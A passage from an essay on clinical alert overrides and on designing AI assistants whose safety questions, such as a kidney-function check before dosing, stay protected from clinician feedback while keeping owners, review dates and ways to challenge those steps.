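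That alert warned that an infected patient was not under the right isolation precautions. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic. The interviews showed that the hospital had just ended universal masking, and that nurses at the site with the most overrides thought responding to the alert was someone else's job. It was originally meant for infection control staff, and the hospital later extended it to nurses and doctors. The team recommended sending it silently to infection control staff alone. A system that learned from the nurses' clicks might have hidden it from the infection control staff who needed it.

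Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 98% of the time. The panel found that the alert was triggered by diagnoses such as depression in a patient's long-term problem list, regardless of why the patient had been admitted. The obvious remedy is to correct what triggers the alert and keep the assessment.

The Mayo team found causes quickly with tools it already had, but it reported no override rates or patient outcomes after the changes, so the benefit to patients is unproven.

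### Making the safe answer the quick one

An investigation may show that clinicians value a safety step but dislike the work it takes. If the assistant can find the kidney result in the patient's record, it can give an adjusted dose immediately. Reading the result might take ten seconds instead of two minutes, which would cut the time needed to prevent one harm from 1,000 minutes to about 83.

The ratings would probably change as well. If the share of clinicians who prefer the dose not adjusted for kidney function fell from 62% to 52%, the gap in reward would fall from 0.49 to 0.08. After training, the assistant would then check kidney function 87% of the time instead of 56%, even without a safety reward. If 60% preferred the adjusted dose, training would raise the figure to 98%, and user feedback would help protect the kidney check.

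Programmers could benefit in the same way. If Composer ran the slow security check from the earlier example in the background while they read the code, it could catch the same security holes without making them wait.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* finds that digital systems are more likely to help nurses when they remove duplicate data entry, put information near the decision and provide a clear way to recover when automation fails. It also warns that time spent checking an AI's output can offset the time saved. The assistant should therefore show the kidney result and its date next to the dose, so the clinician can quickly spot an old test or the wrong patient.

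Some records will have no recent result. If one patient in five lacks one, the assistant still has to ask about those patients, and a clinician used to instant answers may find the question more annoying than before. Redesign reduces the number of conflicts, but the assistant still needs a minimum rate of asking for those that remain.

### Keeping protected steps open to challenge

The main objection to protecting steps from user feedback is that it also protects bad rules. Hospitals have many bad rules, such as the requirement to re-enter a valid resuscitation order at every readmission. At Mayo, around half of the interruptions came from alerts tied to regulations or compliance. If feedback can't stop an assistant from asking a useless question, practitioners may have to answer it for years.

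Clinicians may also stop using the product, and the safety step then does nothing for their patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that a protected assistant asks about kidneys 90% of the time, an unprotected version 56%, and a rival product 10%. If more than 42.5% of clinicians switched to the rival because of the protection, fewer patients overall would get the question than without it. A developer should therefore track how many clinicians leave.

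Protecting a step doesn't have to make it permanent. Each protected step needs a named owner, a review date and a way for practitioners to challenge it. The Mayo team found that nobody was clearly responsible for refining alerts once they were in use, and concluded that every alert needs an owner in the clinic after its launch. The nursing review similarly recommends that hospitals name a clinical purpose for every piece of data they require, retire alerts of little value and give frontline staff a reliable way to raise problems.

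At a review, the owner would repeat the cost-benefit test with current figures. For the kidney question, these would include how long it takes, how often the result changes the dose and how often the assistant asks it unnecessarily. A lack of recent injuries alone would not justify dropping the question, because the question may have prevented them. If the evidence were unclear, the owner could remove the step in a few clinics, have pharmacists check the doses there and count how many needed correcting.

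A challenge should include the case that prompted it, so that the owner can see whether the question was redundant, badly timed or merely unwelcome. The number of complaints could determine how soon the owner reviews a step, but not what they decide. Whoever sent the challenge should get an answer with reasons, since people who hear nothing are likely to stop reporting and find a workaround.

Owners can also grant local exceptions. A hospital where a pharmacist checks every dose against a recent kidney result might switch off the assistant's question, provided the question is switched back on whenever the pharmacist is away.
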